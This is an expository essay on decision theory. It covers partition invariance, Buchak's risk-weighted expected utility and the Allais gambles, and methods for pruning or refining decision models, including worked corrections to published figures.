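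Titelbaum's chapter *Decision Theory* describes Jeffrey's worry that people may be unable to find independent states, and illustrates it with his example of nuclear deterrence. A country must decide whether to arm, knowing that its rival will do the same. War is worth −100 if both are armed and −50 if neither is, while peace is worth 0 with weapons and 50 without them. Disarming is better whether or not war comes. But someone who believes in deterrence might put the chance of war at 0.1 with weapons and 0.8 without, and Jeffrey's rule then gives −10 for arming and −30 for disarming. The dispute over disarmament is largely about those two probabilities, and a table that gives war the same probability under both options cannot represent it.

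Conditional probabilities also cause a problem because they measure evidence as well as influence. Suppose that studying has no effect on the result, and that the figures 0.8 and 0.3 differ only because the students who revise are the ones who already know the material. Studying would still be a good sign, and Jeffrey's rule would still give 7 for studying and 3 for not studying. But by studying, the student would lose 1 unit of utility and gain only a good sign about something he can no longer change.

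Causal decision theorists therefore require states that the person cannot influence. For Brian Skyrms, the states are full specifications of the factors she cannot affect. For David Lewis, they are "dependency hypotheses", each a complete account of how the things she cares about do and do not depend on what she does now. The student's "would pass only if he studied" is a rough dependency hypothesis.

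Lewis's dependency hypotheses are far too detailed for anyone to list. *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* explains that Lewis called a set of states "rich" if, once the option and the state are fixed, learning which dependency hypothesis is true would not change the value. "Pass" and "fail" could be rich if the student cares only about the result and the effort. Stern (2017), in *Interventionist decision theory*, accepts Joyce's complaint that Lewis's theory doesn't apply to small-world decisions, and tries to repair the theory with causal models, which represent causal relations among a limited number of variables.

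Joyce is a causal decision theorist who wants to keep invariance. He replaces the probability of a state given the option with its probability on the supposition that the person were to take the option. For the student who already knows the material, supposing that he studies doesn't change what he knows, so his chance of passing stays the same. The value of each cell must likewise be an average over its possibilities under that supposition. The proof still works because it relied only on the ordinary rules of probability. Joyce concludes that Jeffrey had the right account of how to value a prospect but applied it wrongly to choosing actions.

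### Rules that depend on the level of detail

Some theorists have proposed rules that lack partition invariance, either to describe how people behave or because they think people are right to behave that way. Ahn and Ergin (2007), in *Framing Contingencies*, model a person whose beliefs depend on which events the description lists. Each listed event has a weight, and an event's weight need not equal the sum of the weights of its parts. For instance, she might give "the bus comes" a weight of 0.8 and "the bus doesn't come" 0.2. If someone splits the second event into a strike and a breakdown, she might give each of them 0.15. The weights now add up to 1.1, so after rescaling, her probability that the bus won't come is 0.3 / 1.1, or about 27 percent. It has risen from 20 percent only because the description now lists two ways for the bus to fail to come.

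Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility, which she set out in *Risk and Rationality* (2013), is meant as a theory of rational choice. Buchak thinks a reasonable person may care about how a gamble spreads its outcomes as well as about their average. To apply her rule, order the outcomes from worst to best, with utilities u₁ to uₙ. Expected utility is the worst utility plus each step upward multiplied by the probability of getting at least that far. Buchak first puts these probabilities through a risk function r:

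REU = u₁ + Σ r(P(utility at least uᵢ)) × (uᵢ − uᵢ₋₁), with i running from 2 to n.

If r(p) is below p for every probability between 0 and 1, the person is risk-averse. Buchak's usual example is r(p) = p². With this r, a coin toss between utilities of 0 and 1 is worth 0.25, while its expected utility is 0.5. The value of any gamble is then the average utility of the worse of two independent draws from it.

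Thoma and Weisberg (2017), in *Risk writ large*, use a small example to show that merging outcomes can change a gamble's risk-weighted value. A gamble gives 0, 1 or 2, each with probability 1/3. Its risk-weighted value is (2/3)² × 1 + (1/3)² × 1 = 5/9. Suppose the two lower outcomes are merged. They are equally likely, so their risk-weighted average is (1/2)² × 1 = 1/4. The new gamble gives 1/4 with probability 2/3 and 2 with probability 1/3, and its value is 1/4 + (1/3)² × 7/4 = 4/9. Expected utility would be 1 before and after merging. Merging makes the worst outcome less bad but more likely, and Buchak designed her rule to respond to such changes.

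She accepts that the rule therefore applies only to the grand world, where outcomes specify everything that matters to the person. *Risk and Rationality*, a review of her book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, points out that her method of deriving probabilities and utilities from preferences also has Savage's difficulties with states that depend on acts and with turning grand-world problems into manageable ones.

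### The Allais gambles

The main evidence for Buchak's rule comes from a pair of choices that the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. The first is between A, which gives $1 million for certain, and B, which gives $5 million with probability 0.1, $1 million with probability 0.89 and nothing with probability 0.01. The second is between C, which gives $5 million with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing, and D, which gives $1 million with probability 0.11 and otherwise nothing. Most people prefer A to B, and many of them also prefer C to D.

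No assignment of utilities lets expected utility agree with both preferences. The expected utility of A minus that of B is

0.11 × u($1 million) − 0.1 × u($5 million) − 0.01 × u($0),

and D minus C comes to exactly the same expression. Anyone who prefers A to B should therefore prefer D to C.

Buchak's rule allows the common pattern. If the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million are 0, 1 and 2, and r(p) = p², then A has a higher value than B, and C has a higher value than D, as the middle column of the table shows.

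| Gamble | Value if the money is the final outcome | Value with background risk added |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.887 |
| B | 0.9901 | 0.900 |
| C | 0.02 | −0.073 |
| D | 0.0121 | −0.079 |

Thoma and Weisberg object that this calculation uses a small world, which Buchak's theory forbids. A person who is certain to get a million can still fall ill, lose a lawsuit or have an unusually happy life. They therefore replace each sum of money with a bell curve of possible lives, centred on the utility of the money and with a standard deviation of 0.2. In the results, shown in the right-hand column, C still beats D but B now beats A, so Buchak's rule no longer fits the pattern that motivated it.

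The "worse of two draws" reading explains the reversal. The worse of two draws from the same bell curve falls about 0.113 below the centre on average. Two draws from A always come from the same curve, so A loses the full 0.113. Two draws from B come from the same curve only about 80 percent of the time. When they come from different curves, the worse draw is almost always the one with the lower sum of money, and the background risk hardly matters. B therefore loses only about 0.09. The difference between the two losses is larger than A's initial lead of 0.0099, so B overtakes A.

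Thoma and Weisberg then looked for other settings that would rescue the rule. They tried risk functions of the form r(p) = pˣ for values of x from 1 to 10, in steps of 0.01. A higher x means more risk aversion, and A overtakes B only when x is above 2.57. By then D has overtaken C, so the pattern still fails. Raising the standard deviation from 0.2 to as much as 1 made the failure worse.

Lowering the standard deviation to 0.1 restores the Allais pattern for x between 2.05 and almost 2.9, but at 0.19 x has to lie somewhere between 2.5 and 2.6. Thoma and Weisberg find both ends of this range of standard deviations implausible. A standard deviation of 0.1 means being certain, to more than twenty decimal places, that life with the million will turn out better than the life one now expects. Higher standard deviations require a very particular attitude to risk, although the Allais pattern is common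 among ordinary people. Thoma and Weisberg also consider the risk function p² extreme, because someone who has it and whose utility is proportional to money would refuse a coin toss that could lose her $100 or win her $299.

Thoma and Weisberg consider two replies. The first is that people see the million as a plain improvement on their present lives, and may set the limits of a decision wherever they like. Thoma and Weisberg answer that the rule's advice would then depend on how someone framed the choice, and that she would care about the missing details in other contexts, such as an illness that would keep her from enjoying the money. The second reply is that she needs a simpler method because the grand world is too complicated. They answer that small-world expected utility would serve her better, because Buchak herself says that the two rules mostly agree in the grand world, given plausible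 assumptions, and expected utility gives the same answer in both worlds.

The other reply is that money protects people from misfortune, so the curve for $1 million should be narrower than the curve for nothing, and the curve for $5 million narrower still. Thoma and Weisberg tried standard deviations of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, and B still beat A. They searched more widely and found combinations that work, but only with x between 2.1 and 2.7 and very small standard deviations for the two larger sums. They add that this would defend the preference for the wrong reason, since people choose A because they are sure to get the money, not because rich people have steadier lives.

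### Buchak's answers

In *Replies to Commentators*, Buchak (2017) first argues for different curves and utilities. She thinks $5 million is probably worth less than twice as much as $1 million to most people. If utility is the logarithm of wealth, this holds for anyone who starts with less than roughly a third of a million dollars. She also proposes lopsided curves, on which life with a million will probably be great but has a long tail of worse possibilities, and life without it will probably be fine but has a long tail of better ones. With $5 million worth 1.3 times as much as $1 million, and r(p) = p², she recovers the Allais pattern with a spread of up to 0.17.

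For a lopsided curve like hers, 0.17 is a scale parameter, and the standard deviation is only about 0.106, close to the value she had agreed was implausibly small. Her curves overlap more than the original ones, but they still give a chance of only about 3 in 10 million that life with the million turns out no better than the average life without it. They also make it almost impossible for a person with $1 million to do as well as the average person with $5 million, and nothing in her argument about financial security supports that.

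Buchak's other answer is that the Allais gambles are a thought experiment, in which people are supposed to treat the money as if it were valuable in itself. Someone who doesn't has not accepted the set-up, like someone who answers the trolley problem by offering to jump on the tracks. On this reading, the simple table is already the grand world. Buchak notes that people show the same pattern when the prizes are grades or health, which are closer to final outcomes. She says that if they wrongly apply the same reasoning to real money, her rule rightly does not justify doing so.

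Joyce explained the pattern differently, by two tendencies that he and Buchak both consider irrational. People give losses more weight than equal gains, and the description of a choice affects what they count as a loss. Still, some people do seem to reason as Buchak describes. She cites a small 2003 study by Oliver, in which 14 of 38 people showed the pattern in choices about health. Of the seven who explained both of their choices, two gave reasons like Buchak's, two gave reasons like Joyce's, and three gave a mixture. She also cites MacCrimmon's 1968 experiments, where about 40 percent of the subjects chose the Allais pattern, but 80 percent in one experiment and 50 percent in the other judged a written argument for it the more logical.

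The thought-experiment answer may save her account of that reasoning, but it leaves her rule with little use in ordinary life, where every sum of money comes with background risk. Thoma (2019), in *Risk aversion and the long run*, reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. If people evaluate whole courses of action over time, as many theorists think they should, Buchak's rule recommends approximately the same choices as expected utility. If they may frame their decisions more freely, the rule no longer represents a stable attitude to risk.

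Buchak regards the need for more facts as a merit, because the spread of final outcomes is what matters to a risk-averse person. That is a coherent view of what rationality requires, but someone with a small decision table and an afternoon to decide still has a good reason to prefer a rule that works at that level of detail.

### What invariance leaves open

Partition invariance makes a coarse table safe only if each cell holds the right average, which can depend on the option as well as the state. Suppose "pass" covers both a distinction, worth 14 to the student, and a bare pass, worth 9. He has a 0.8 chance of passing whether he crams or reads the whole course, but cramming subtracts 1 from the value of his result and reading subtracts 2. If he crams, a fifth of his passes would be distinctions, so a pass is worth 0.2 × 14 + 0.8 × 9 = 10 on average. If he reads, three-fifths would be distinctions,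 so the average is 12. Cramming is then worth 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7 and reading 0.8 × 12 − 2 = 7.6. If he writes 10 for "pass" in both rows, he calculates the value of reading as 0.8 × 10 − 2 = 6 and crams.

The proof assumes that the averages are already known, but a person may not know how much she values a distinction until she thinks about it. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) shows that, under quite general conditions, clarifying one's values before choosing has positive expected utility, just as gathering free information about the world does. So the utilities in the table's cells need refining as well as the probabilities.

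Invariance does not protect against leaving out a possibility. The proof assumes that every possibility belongs to some state, but at the bus stop the strike belongs to none. Even if she splits light and heavy traffic into a hundred finer columns, the bus will still score 1.5 instead of 0.6, its real value. A catch-all column for everything else would make the list complete, but she would need to give it a probability and a value.

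The proof also deals with one option at a time. It guarantees that the bus and the walk keep their values when she redraws the columns, but that doesn't help if the best way to get to her appointment is a taxi she never listed.

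## Decision analysts: add detail while it is worth its cost

The woman at the bus stop would have had to stop and consider other ways to travel before she thought of a taxi, and that would have taken time she could have spent walking. Decision analysts treat stopping to think as another choice with benefits and drawbacks. In their view, a state, an option or a better estimate belongs in the model if it is likely to improve the final choice enough to justify the time, effort or money needed to add it. To apply this idea, an analyst can start with a very large model and remove most of it, or start with a small one and add to it.

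### Cutting down a large model

Heckerman and Horvitz (2013), in *Problem Formulation as the Reduction of a Decision Model*, take the first approach. The paper, first presented in 1990, concerns a computer model of internal medicine with 534 diseases, 4,040 findings such as symptoms and test results, and 40,740 links from diseases to the findings they can cause. Each disease is either present or absent, so the number of possible combinations of diseases has 161 digits. Assembling the medical knowledge behind the model had already taken more than 25 person-years.

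Heckerman and Horvitz added treatments and utilities, because probabilities alone are not enough to decide which diseases a doctor should consider. A program that lists only the likely diseases will probably leave out syphilis if its probability is 0.01. But penicillin has few side effects and untreated syphilis is very harmful, so the doctor should probably consider syphilis anyway.

They therefore give each treatment a threshold for each disease it treats. The threshold is the lowest probability of the disease at which the treatment is worth giving, assuming the patient has no other disease and receives no other treatment. In the simplest case, a treatment's side effects do a fixed harm c, and the treatment brings a benefit g if the disease is present. If the disease has probability p, the treatment is worth giving when p × g is at least c, so the threshold is c/g. If untreated syphilis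 were 500 times as bad as the side effects of penicillin, the threshold would be 0.002, and a probability of 0.01 would be well above it.

The program then builds a small model for each patient:

1. It calculates all the thresholds once, since they don't depend on the patient.
2. It uses the patient's findings to calculate the probability of each disease, or an upper limit on that probability if the exact calculation would take too long.
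3. It rules out a treatment if, for every disease the treatment is meant for, the probability or upper limit is below the threshold.
4. It deletes every component of the patient's utility that depends only on treatments it has ruled out, and then every disease and treatment that no longer has any connection to the patient's utility.

Step 3 can greatly simplify the problem. For example, a red eye may come from either of two herpes infections of the cornea. Prednisone treats one but can seriously harm a patient with the other, so a doctor considering it has to think about both infections together. Once the program rules out prednisone, it can decide on the remaining treatment for each infection separately.

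Heckerman and Horvitz call a pruning method sound if it always leads to the same treatments as the full model. Their own method is not sound, because it compares each disease's probability with its threshold separately. Suppose a treatment costs 3 and gains 10 against either of two diseases, so its threshold for each is 0.3. If a patient has a 0.25 chance of each disease, both probabilities are below the threshold and the method drops the treatment. But the expected gain is 0.25 × 10 + 0.25 × 10 = 5, which is 2 more than the cost.

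They conjectured that such cases would be rare, and planned to test this after building more of the model. Their own example does sound unusual, because both probabilities fall just below the thresholds, but the same thing can happen when the probabilities are much lower. If the treatment works against ten diseases, each with a probability of 0.05, the expected gain is again 5, although each probability is only a sixth of the threshold. Broad-spectrum antibiotics are roughly this kind of treatment.

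If the gains simply add up, as they do here, an easy fix is to divide each disease's probability by its threshold and keep the treatment if the sum is more than 1. For the two diseases, the sum is about 1.67.

Deciding on treatments separately is also risky because a patient's possible diseases may not be independent. Heckerman and Horvitz measure utility by asking what chance of immediate death a patient would accept in return for a cure, and they multiply the results for different diseases. Grant and Quiggin's condition for ignoring part of a situation allows utilities that multiply, but it also requires the ignored events to be independent of the others. Diseases in the medical model start out independent, but two diseases become dependent once the patient has a symptom that either could cause, because finding one then makes the other less likely.

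Suppose exactly one of two diseases is responsible for a patient's symptoms, and each has probability 0.5. The first lowers his utility from 1 to 0.8 if untreated. A treatment cures it, but the side effects leave him at 0.89 whether or not he has the disease. If the model includes only the first disease, the treatment isn't worth giving, because his expected utility without it is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.9. The second disease has no treatment and halves his utility. When the model includes it too, his expected utility is 0.5 × 0.89 + 0.5 × 0.89 × 0.5, or about 0.67, with the treatment and 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.65 without it. He should now have the treatment, because its side effects take away less utility if he has the second disease, which has already halved it.

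Heckerman and Horvitz assume that including an unnecessary treatment in the small model does little harm, while omitting a necessary one does a lot. Using upper limits in step 3 fits this assumption, since it makes the program keep more treatments. But when the rule fails in the way they describe, it omits a necessary treatment, which is the more harmful mistake.

Their approach partly answers the complaint that testing whether a feature matters requires the larger model one was trying to avoid. In medicine, somebody can build the larger model once and use it for thousands of patients. Heckerman and Horvitz accept that this may be impossible in other areas, such as stock trading, where unforeseeable situations are common. Pruning also can't add anything to the model, so it doesn't help a patient whose disease is not among the 534.

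### Building up a small one

Kim Leng Poh and Eric Horvitz (2013) start with a small model. Their paper *Reasoning about the Value of Decision-Model Refinement*, which dates from 1993, proposes a way to calculate how much a given improvement to that model is worth before anyone makes it.

Let μₖ be the expected utility that option k will turn out to have once the analyst has refined the model. She doesn't know these numbers yet, but she can assign probabilities to them. The expected value of refinement is

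EVR = E[max μₖ] − max E[μₖ],

where each maximum is taken over the options. The first term is what she can expect if she refines the model and then picks the best option. The second is what she can expect if she picks the option that looks best now.

At the bus stop, the bus scored 1.5 and walking scored 1. Suppose the woman thinks a few minutes' research would change the bus's score to 0.5 or 2.5, with equal probability. After the research she would walk in the first case and take the bus in the second, for an average of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2.5 = 1.75. The research is worth 1.75 − 1.5 = 0.25. If the research could only change the bus's score to 1.2 or 1.8, she would take the bus either way and the research would be worth nothing.

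The value of refinement is never negative, and it is zero when no result of the refinement would change the choice. It therefore quantifies the everyday test of relevance.

Poh and Horvitz distinguish three kinds of refinement. Quantitative refinement improves the probabilities or utilities already in the table. Conceptual refinement changes what the table lists, for instance by splitting a state or adding an option. Structural refinement adds or removes a variable that other probabilities depend on, such as wind speed in a rain forecast. Buying information before choosing, for example from a weather service, is a special case of structural refinement.

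### The party example

Poh and Horvitz use the example of a host who must decide where to hold a party. They start with a table whose only states are "rain" and "sunny", in which being outdoors in the sun has a utility of 1. They then split rain into downpour and drizzle, and also consider adding the porch as a third location. The utilities in the rain columns are averages, because the host has not yet thought hard about them.

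| | Downpour (0.2) | Drizzle (0.2) | Sunny (0.6) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outdoors | 0 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.620 |
| Indoors | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.610 |
| Porch | 0.22 | 0.42 | 0.81 | 0.614 |

We first value the split without the porch. The host is sure that being outdoors in a downpour has a utility of 0. Each of the other three utilities in the rain columns could turn out up to 0.05 higher or lower, with every value in that range equally likely.

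The outdoor score, μ₁, will then be equally likely to fall anywhere from 0.61 to 0.63. The indoor score, μ₂, adds two uncertain utilities, so it lies between 0.59 and 0.63 and is most likely to be near 0.61. Above 0.61, its probability density is 2500 × (0.63 − μ₂).

The host would hold the party outdoors without further thought, so the extra thought pays only if μ₂ turns out higher than μ₁. If μ₁ equals m, the average gain is

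∫ (μ₂ − m) × 2500 × (0.63 − μ₂) dμ₂ = 2500 × (0.63 − m)³ / 6,

with μ₂ running from m to 0.63. Since μ₁ has a density of 50 between 0.61 and 0.63, averaging over m gives

∫ 50 × 2500 × (0.63 − m)³ / 6 dm = 50 × 2500 × 0.02⁴ / 24 ≈ 0.0008.

Poh and Horvitz give the gain as 0.3008, which can't be right. Neither location can score more than 0.63, so the gain over 0.62 can't exceed 0.01. They subtract 0.620 from 0.9208, and the 0.9208 is probably a slip for 0.6208.

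For the porch, they treat the utilities of the other two locations as settled, so outdoors scores exactly 0.62. The porch's utilities in a downpour and in drizzle are each uncertain by 0.05 either way. Each counts for only 0.2 of the total, so the porch's score, μ₃, must lie between 0.594 and 0.634. The value of assessing it properly is

∫ (μ₃ − 0.62) × 2500 × (0.634 − μ₃) dμ₃ = 2500 × 0.014³ / 6 ≈ 0.0011,

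with μ₃ running from 0.62 to 0.634. Poh and Horvitz print 0.00568, because they let the porch's score range from 0.564 to 0.664, as if the weights of 0.2 were not there.

They also calculate the value of two quantitative refinements to the original table, in which indoors scored 0.61 and outdoors 0.60. One is a better estimate of the probability of rain, which they take to lie between 0.3 and 0.5, and the other is a better estimate of the indoor utilities. The table below compares their results with the values that follow from their inputs.

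| Refinement | Value printed by Poh and Horvitz | Value from their inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Better probability of rain | 0.0224 | 0.0227 |
| Better indoor utilities | 0.0273 | 0.0044 |
| Adding the porch | 0.0057 | 0.0011 |
| Splitting rain | 0.3008 | 0.0008 |

The correction doesn't change the general formula, but it does change the ranking, which matters because the method is meant to direct effort. In the printed figures, splitting rain is worth over fifty times as much as adding the porch. In the corrected figures, adding the porch is worth slightly more than splitting rain, which drops from first place to last.

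The split also changes which option is better, an effect these numbers do not include. In the original table, being outdoors in the rain was worth 0, and the host should have chosen indoors. In the new one, it is worth 0 in a downpour and 0.10 in drizzle, an average of 0.05, which is enough to put outdoors ahead. Partition invariance did not prevent this change because the original cell did not hold the right average. By the new table's figures, moving the party outdoors gains 0.01, about twelve times the calculated value of refinement. The host gets this gain from rough estimates for the two kinds of rain, before doing any of the careful assessment whose value the formula calculates.

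### When to stop

Refinement takes time, so Poh and Horvitz subtract the value of that time from the refinement's expected value. They count the time needed to assess the new probabilities and utilities and the extra time needed to solve a larger model. The analyst should choose the refinement and amount of effort with the highest net value, and stop when every available refinement has a negative net value. If an hour of the host's time is worth 0.005 on the party's scale, ten minutes' thought about drizzle would cancel its entire expected gain, while a better estimate of the probability of rain would justify more than four hours.

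The best plan may involve several refinements in a particular order, and each one changes the value of the rest. Checking every sequence would take far too long. Poh and Horvitz therefore suggest a greedy procedure that calculates the value of each refinement as if it were the last, carries out the best one, and then repeats.

This can stop too early. Suppose two possible nuisances each have a 0.5 chance of lowering the bus's score by 0.3. The bus's expected score is then 1.2, and walking still scores 1. Investigating one nuisance would change the bus's expected score to 1.05 or 1.35. She would take the bus either way, so the investigation is worth nothing. But investigating both has a 0.25 chance of revealing that the bus scores 0.9. She would then walk and gain 0.1, so investigating both is worth 0.025. Poh and Horvitz propose looking two steps ahead when no single step seems worthwhile,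 which would solve this case but not a similar one with three nuisances.

Added detail can also have drawbacks that their formula leaves out. *Improving the quality of modelling evidence used for tuberculosis policy evaluation* warns that more detail does not necessarily make a model's results more valid, and that complexity makes errors harder to find and surprising results harder to explain. The party example, with three locations and three kinds of weather, was already complicated enough to produce several mistakes.

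### Where the probabilities come from

The formula requires probabilities for what a refinement will reveal, and it isn't obvious how anyone could know them before doing the work. Poh and Horvitz acknowledge that their method depends on these probabilities, but they suspect that experienced analysts can supply them, since such analysts have strong intuitions about which improvements tend to be worthwhile. A computer system that builds many models could also keep records of how much each kind of refinement changed its recommendations.

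These are reasonable answers for familiar work. If one in five earlier planning sessions produced an option worth 0.05 more than the best on the list, another session has an expected value of about 0.01, even though nobody knows what the new option would be. Such records are less useful for an unusual decision. They can also mislead, because a session that missed a better option would count as one that found nothing if nobody ever noticed the miss.

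The porch example leaves out the hardest part of the problem. By the time Poh and Horvitz calculate the porch's value, somebody has already thought of it and estimated how good it would be in each kind of weather, so only a few hundredths of a point remain uncertain.

Medical researchers have used the same kind of calculation where they can estimate the probabilities from data instead of relying on intuition. *Value of Information Analysis for External Validation of Risk Prediction Models* (2022) considers a doctor who can treat nobody, everybody, or only the patients that a statistical model classifies as high-risk. A small sample leaves it uncertain which policy is best, but researchers can estimate the size of that uncertainty from the sample itself. The expected gain from learning the truth is the average of the best policy's benefit in each possible case, minus the benefit of the policy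 that looks best now. This is Poh and Horvitz's formula with perfect knowledge as the refinement. In the case study, the expected gain was only 0.0005 in net benefit, a measure that weighs patients rightly treated against those treated needlessly.

Valuing a change to a model's structure is harder, though the structure can affect the advice. *Using Parameter Constraints to Choose State Structures in Cost-Effectiveness Modelling* discusses whether to merge high-risk and low-risk heart disease into one state, and reports that different structures led to different recommendations in models of breast cancer and of chickenpox vaccination. *Expected value of the additional state in evaluating the method of quantification*, a study of high blood pressure, argues that modellers choose which complications to include by their importance but have no method for judging it, and proposes measuring what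 each extra state is worth. *The implications of policy modeling assumptions for the projected impact* finds that simplifying assumptions can change the results of models of a tax on sugary drinks, and recommends at least discussing such effects when modellers cannot quantify them.

*One Goodness-of-Fit Test Is Not Enough* (2026) describes tests that show what is wrong with a model that predicts a patient's risk. Rescaling the predictions fixes some errors. Others call for retraining or new information, because the model treats patients with different risks as alike. In a decision table, the tests can show that a state is too coarse and suggest which variable would split it. But they measure only how well the predictions fit the data, and a poor fit may not change which treatment a doctor should choose.

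### Deciding how to decide

Even an analyst who has all the probabilities faces an infinite regress. Choosing which refinement to make is also a decision, so she has to decide how carefully to make it, then how carefully to make that second decision, and so on. Savage noticed a related difficulty in 1967. Someone who bets on a remote digit of π would have to compute the digit to comply fully with expected utility theory, even if the computation cost more than the prize. He asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking without creating a paradox.

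Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, gives a similar example. A person can take $100, or a prize worth nothing if a certain 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it isn't. He could try to compute the answer, but he may not know how hard that will be, so he could first look for a better method, perhaps by buying a book of algorithms. Each way of resolving his uncertainty is a new option with its own uncertainty. Hanti Lin's *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide* (2014) includes in the same regress the question of whether one has worked out enough alternatives, so it also covers the missing taxi.

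Barton Lipman proves that the regress can be closed. He starts with a set of options, adds the person's uncertainty about them, adds every way of reducing that uncertainty as a further option, and repeats. Repeating this infinitely many times is generally not enough, because a plan that draws on every level in turn doesn't belong to any single level. But if the construction continues long enough past infinity, and each computation can use only a limited part of the uncertainty, it reaches a point where another round adds nothing. The model then contains every option for thinking further and all the person's uncertainty about those options. Lipman argues that the person must choose whatever looks best to them in this model, since nothing else could explain the choice.

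The economist, not the person, carries out this construction, in order to describe the person. Lipman's proof therefore shows that an economist can, without contradiction, describe someone with limited powers of reasoning as choosing the best way to decide, but it doesn't help the person find that way. Lipman stresses that the proof gives no method for building the final model, and that it takes the person's view of his options as given, however mistaken it may be.

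The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that such enormous models describe problems people really face. In *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality* (2022), he also rejects Jon Elster's proposal to stop the regress at some level and accept whatever is good enough. Deciding what counts as good enough, and in what order to search, can itself take deliberation, so the regress returns.

Thorstad's own solution is to judge each level separately. How to act, how to deliberate about it, and how to choose a method of deliberation are three different problems. People face only the levels at which they have options, which may be the first few. At higher levels the best choice may be to do nothing, because further thought would take too much effort or be too unreliable.

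Thorstad uses a well-known puzzle to show why the levels should stay separate. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many intelligent people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. He argues that their answer and their reasoning are both irrational, but that their decision not to check may have been rational, since nobody can check every quick answer. Similarly, a host who sensibly stops before thinking of the porch may still hold the party in the wrong place. Even when it was reasonable to stop refining a model, its advice may be wrong.

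The regress also seems less serious given the amounts at stake. Thinking about whether to refine a model can't be worth more than the refinement could gain. The porch can't beat outdoors by more than 0.014, so the host can't gain more than that by thinking about whether to consider it. This limit depends on the host's estimates, and it would be far too low if there were a risk of lightning that nobody had thought of.

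### A model that is just good enough

Lawrence Phillips, a decision analyst at the London School of Economics, uses a less formal rule for stopping. *A theory of requisite decision models* (Phillips, 1984) calls a model requisite if its form and content are sufficient to solve a particular problem. The analyst builds the model with the people who have the problem. If the results make them uneasy, they look for what is missing and change the model. They also vary its numbers. They stop when these changes produce no new intuitions.

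*Requisite decision modelling* (1982), Phillips's first published case, describes a British manufacturer whose best-selling product had nearly killed a user. The managing director wanted to introduce a safer design before the government banned the old one, but the board had refused for eleven months. Phillips drew a tree of possible events for each choice. When the director saw it, he remembered that the company's previous product launch had gone badly, so they added the possibility of another troubled launch.

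In *Decision Analysis for Practitioners*, Phillips (2025) reports an expected value of £81.6 million for the new product and £77.2 million for the old one. A clear launch had a probability of 0.6 and would make the new product worth £88.8 million. It follows that a troubled launch would make it worth £70.8 million, less than the old product. Leaving out this possibility would have increased the new product's lead from £4.4 million to £11.6 million.

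The larger tree also suggested an option that nobody had listed, spending money to make a clear launch more likely. The director asked whether he could justify spending up to £11.6 million to guarantee one, and Phillips agreed. The limit should have been £7.2 million on the tree's figures, because the new product was worth £81.6 million without the extra spending. The director thought he could get close to a guarantee for less than half of £11.6 million, so the idea still made sense.

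Several board members disputed the probabilities and values. Phillips changed the tree to match their views and found that the old product was the better choice only if he made three of the changes together. No board member believed all three, so the board approved the new product without agreeing on the numbers. Changing the disputed numbers is an easy way to apply the test of relevance, because it shows which disagreements can't change the choice and so don't need to be settled.

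Unease about a model can also be a sign that it is too coarse. Phillips once helped a group of experts compare the chemicals that make medical scans clearer. They couldn't agree on how much weight to give each benefit and risk, because the weights depended on the patient's age and condition. He asked them to imagine a typical patient. They did, but then objected that the resulting model would not apply to many of their real patients. They eventually described eight types of patient and agreed on separate weights for each. Phillips had taken the idea of a typical patient from his work with drug regulators, who decide for whole populations, while these doctors decided for one person at a time.

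A model can be requisite even when its numbers are rough. During the 2009 flu pandemic, staff at the European Medicines Agency considered whether to approve vaccines at the end of September or wait a month for better data. Their decision tree had 24 possible outcomes. It gave an expected 216,500 deaths and serious illnesses with approval in September and 291,547 with approval in October. Waiting would have been better if the probability of a moderate pandemic, given the delay, had been above 0.84, but nobody at the first meeting thought it was that high. The agency approved the vaccines at the end of September.

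These cases show that small models can help groups reach a decision, but they are weaker evidence that the decisions were good. Phillips reports them himself, and he has no comparison with similar groups that used larger models or none. He later wrote that another sign of a requisite model is that the decision maker no longer feels uneasy. In one case, the head of a computer company was deciding how to invest £200 million. He tried different assumptions until he announced that he knew what to do, but Phillips never learned what he decided.

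People may also run out of new intuitions because they are tired or all have the same background. Phillips recommends including people with different views, making use of their disagreements, and having a neutral specialist run the meeting, which should bring out more of what the group knows. But varying the numbers in a tree tests only the events and options already in it. If the director had not remembered the earlier launch, the board could have tried every probability in the tree without discovering that a troubled launch was missing.

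## Binmore, Shafer and Gigerenzer: many real decisions lie outside the theory's range

A manager who notices that a troubled launch is missing from her decision tree can add it and recalculate. Binmore doubts that expected utility theory applies at all to decisions that can keep producing such surprises. He compares the theory to Euclid's geometry, which works well locally. The angles of a triangle drawn in a field add up to 180 degrees as nearly as anyone can measure, but those of a triangle covering a large part of the earth add up to much more. People go wrong when they apply Euclid's axioms to the whole globe, and Binmore thinks economists make the same mistake when they treat Savage's axioms as the rational way to make every decision.

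### Why consistency takes work

Savage's axioms require a person's choices to be consistent with each other, but not to be accurate. Physicists still use both quantum theory and relativity, although the two conflict, because each predicts accurately in its own area. But as Binmore reads Savage, consistency matters because people can improve their judgements by checking them against one another.

Suppose the woman at the bus stop puts the chance of heavy traffic at 0.5. She also puts the chance of rain at 0.4, and the chance of heavy traffic at 0.8 if it rains and 0.5 if it doesn't. Her last three figures imply that the chance of heavy traffic is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.62, which conflicts with her first figure, so she has to change something. If she trusts her judgements about rain more, she raises the first figure to 0.62. The bus is then worth 3 × 0.38 = 1.14 instead of 1.5, which is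 only just better than walking.

Savage did this himself. He gave inconsistent answers to the Allais gambles when he met Allais in Paris, and revised them once he saw the conflict.

To make her judgements fully consistent, a person would have to imagine every course of events she might face, ask what she would believe in each, and adjust her answers until they all agreed. One set of starting probabilities would then reproduce all her judgements through Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. She would arrive at the starting probabilities last, whereas Binmore complains that many modern Bayesians begin with them and have no good account of where they come from. Some give every state the same probability when they know nothing about which is likelier, but someone who knows so little can hardly be sure that she has the right list of states.

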